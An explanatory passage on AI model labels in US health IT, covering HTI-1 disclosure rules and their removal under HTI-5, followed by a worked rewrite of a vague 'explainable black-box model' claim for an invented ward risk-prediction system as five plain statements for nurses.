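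US rules had given health records vendors another reason to fill in labels by requiring them to disclose 31 source attributes from January 2025. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* added fields for these attributes. They included who had paid for a tool and how its developer would monitor it, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

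Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC's final rule of October 2026 eliminates the model card requirement, as ONC had proposed. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, and the rest on January 1, 2027. After that, hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it, for instance when they negotiate a contract.

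### Rewriting "an explainable black-box model"

The vendor of System D could accurately call it "an explainable black-box model". A nurse who read this would learn that the system gives some kind of reasons and that nobody can follow its full calculation. The five statements below are more useful. Like System D itself, the details about testing and inputs are invented.

1. What it predicts: The percentage is the chance that this patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours, given the care that ward patients usually receive. Of every 100 patients with a score of 11%, about 11 do.
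2. What we tested it on: We tested it on 20,000 adults on general wards in three hospitals, including this one. We have not tested it on children, on maternity wards or in intensive care.
3. What the chart shows: The chart starts at 4%, the average risk for adults on general wards. It shows how three of the model's 300 inputs moved this patient's score. Fast breathing added 3 points, lactate added 5, and age took away 1.
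4. What the chart does not show: It does not show what is making the patient ill, or how far the risk would fall if you treated it. It leaves out 297 inputs, some of which may have raised or lowered the score a lot.
5. When to disregard the score: Disregard it if the lactate or breathing measurement looks wrong, or if the patient had a seizure shortly before the lactate test. A seizure can raise lactate, and the model has no information about seizures. If you are worried about a patient with a low score, call a doctor anyway.

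The first statement mentions usual care to guard against the mistake in the asthma case. Vendors are most likely to leave out the fourth. *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, a 2026 proposal, includes a field for it, which covers whether a model uses interpretability methods and what their limitations are.

Only the third and fourth statements depend on the chart. System C has the same model but no chart, so its vendor could use the other three almost unchanged, and a nurse would need them just as much.

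Five statements are too many to read during an emergency. The vendor could put the third and fourth beside the chart and the first two behind a link. The fifth would work best as a short note that appears only when it applies, such as when the patient's record mentions a seizure. A note like this seemed to help in the apartment-price experiments, and a rare, specific note is less likely to annoy nurses than a disclaimer on every screen.

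The wording needs testing too. The hospital could ask nurses whether this patient's score would fall by five points if the lactate returned to normal. The correct answer is that they cannot know this from the chart. If many nurses answer "yes" after reading the fourth statement, the vendor should rewrite that statement.
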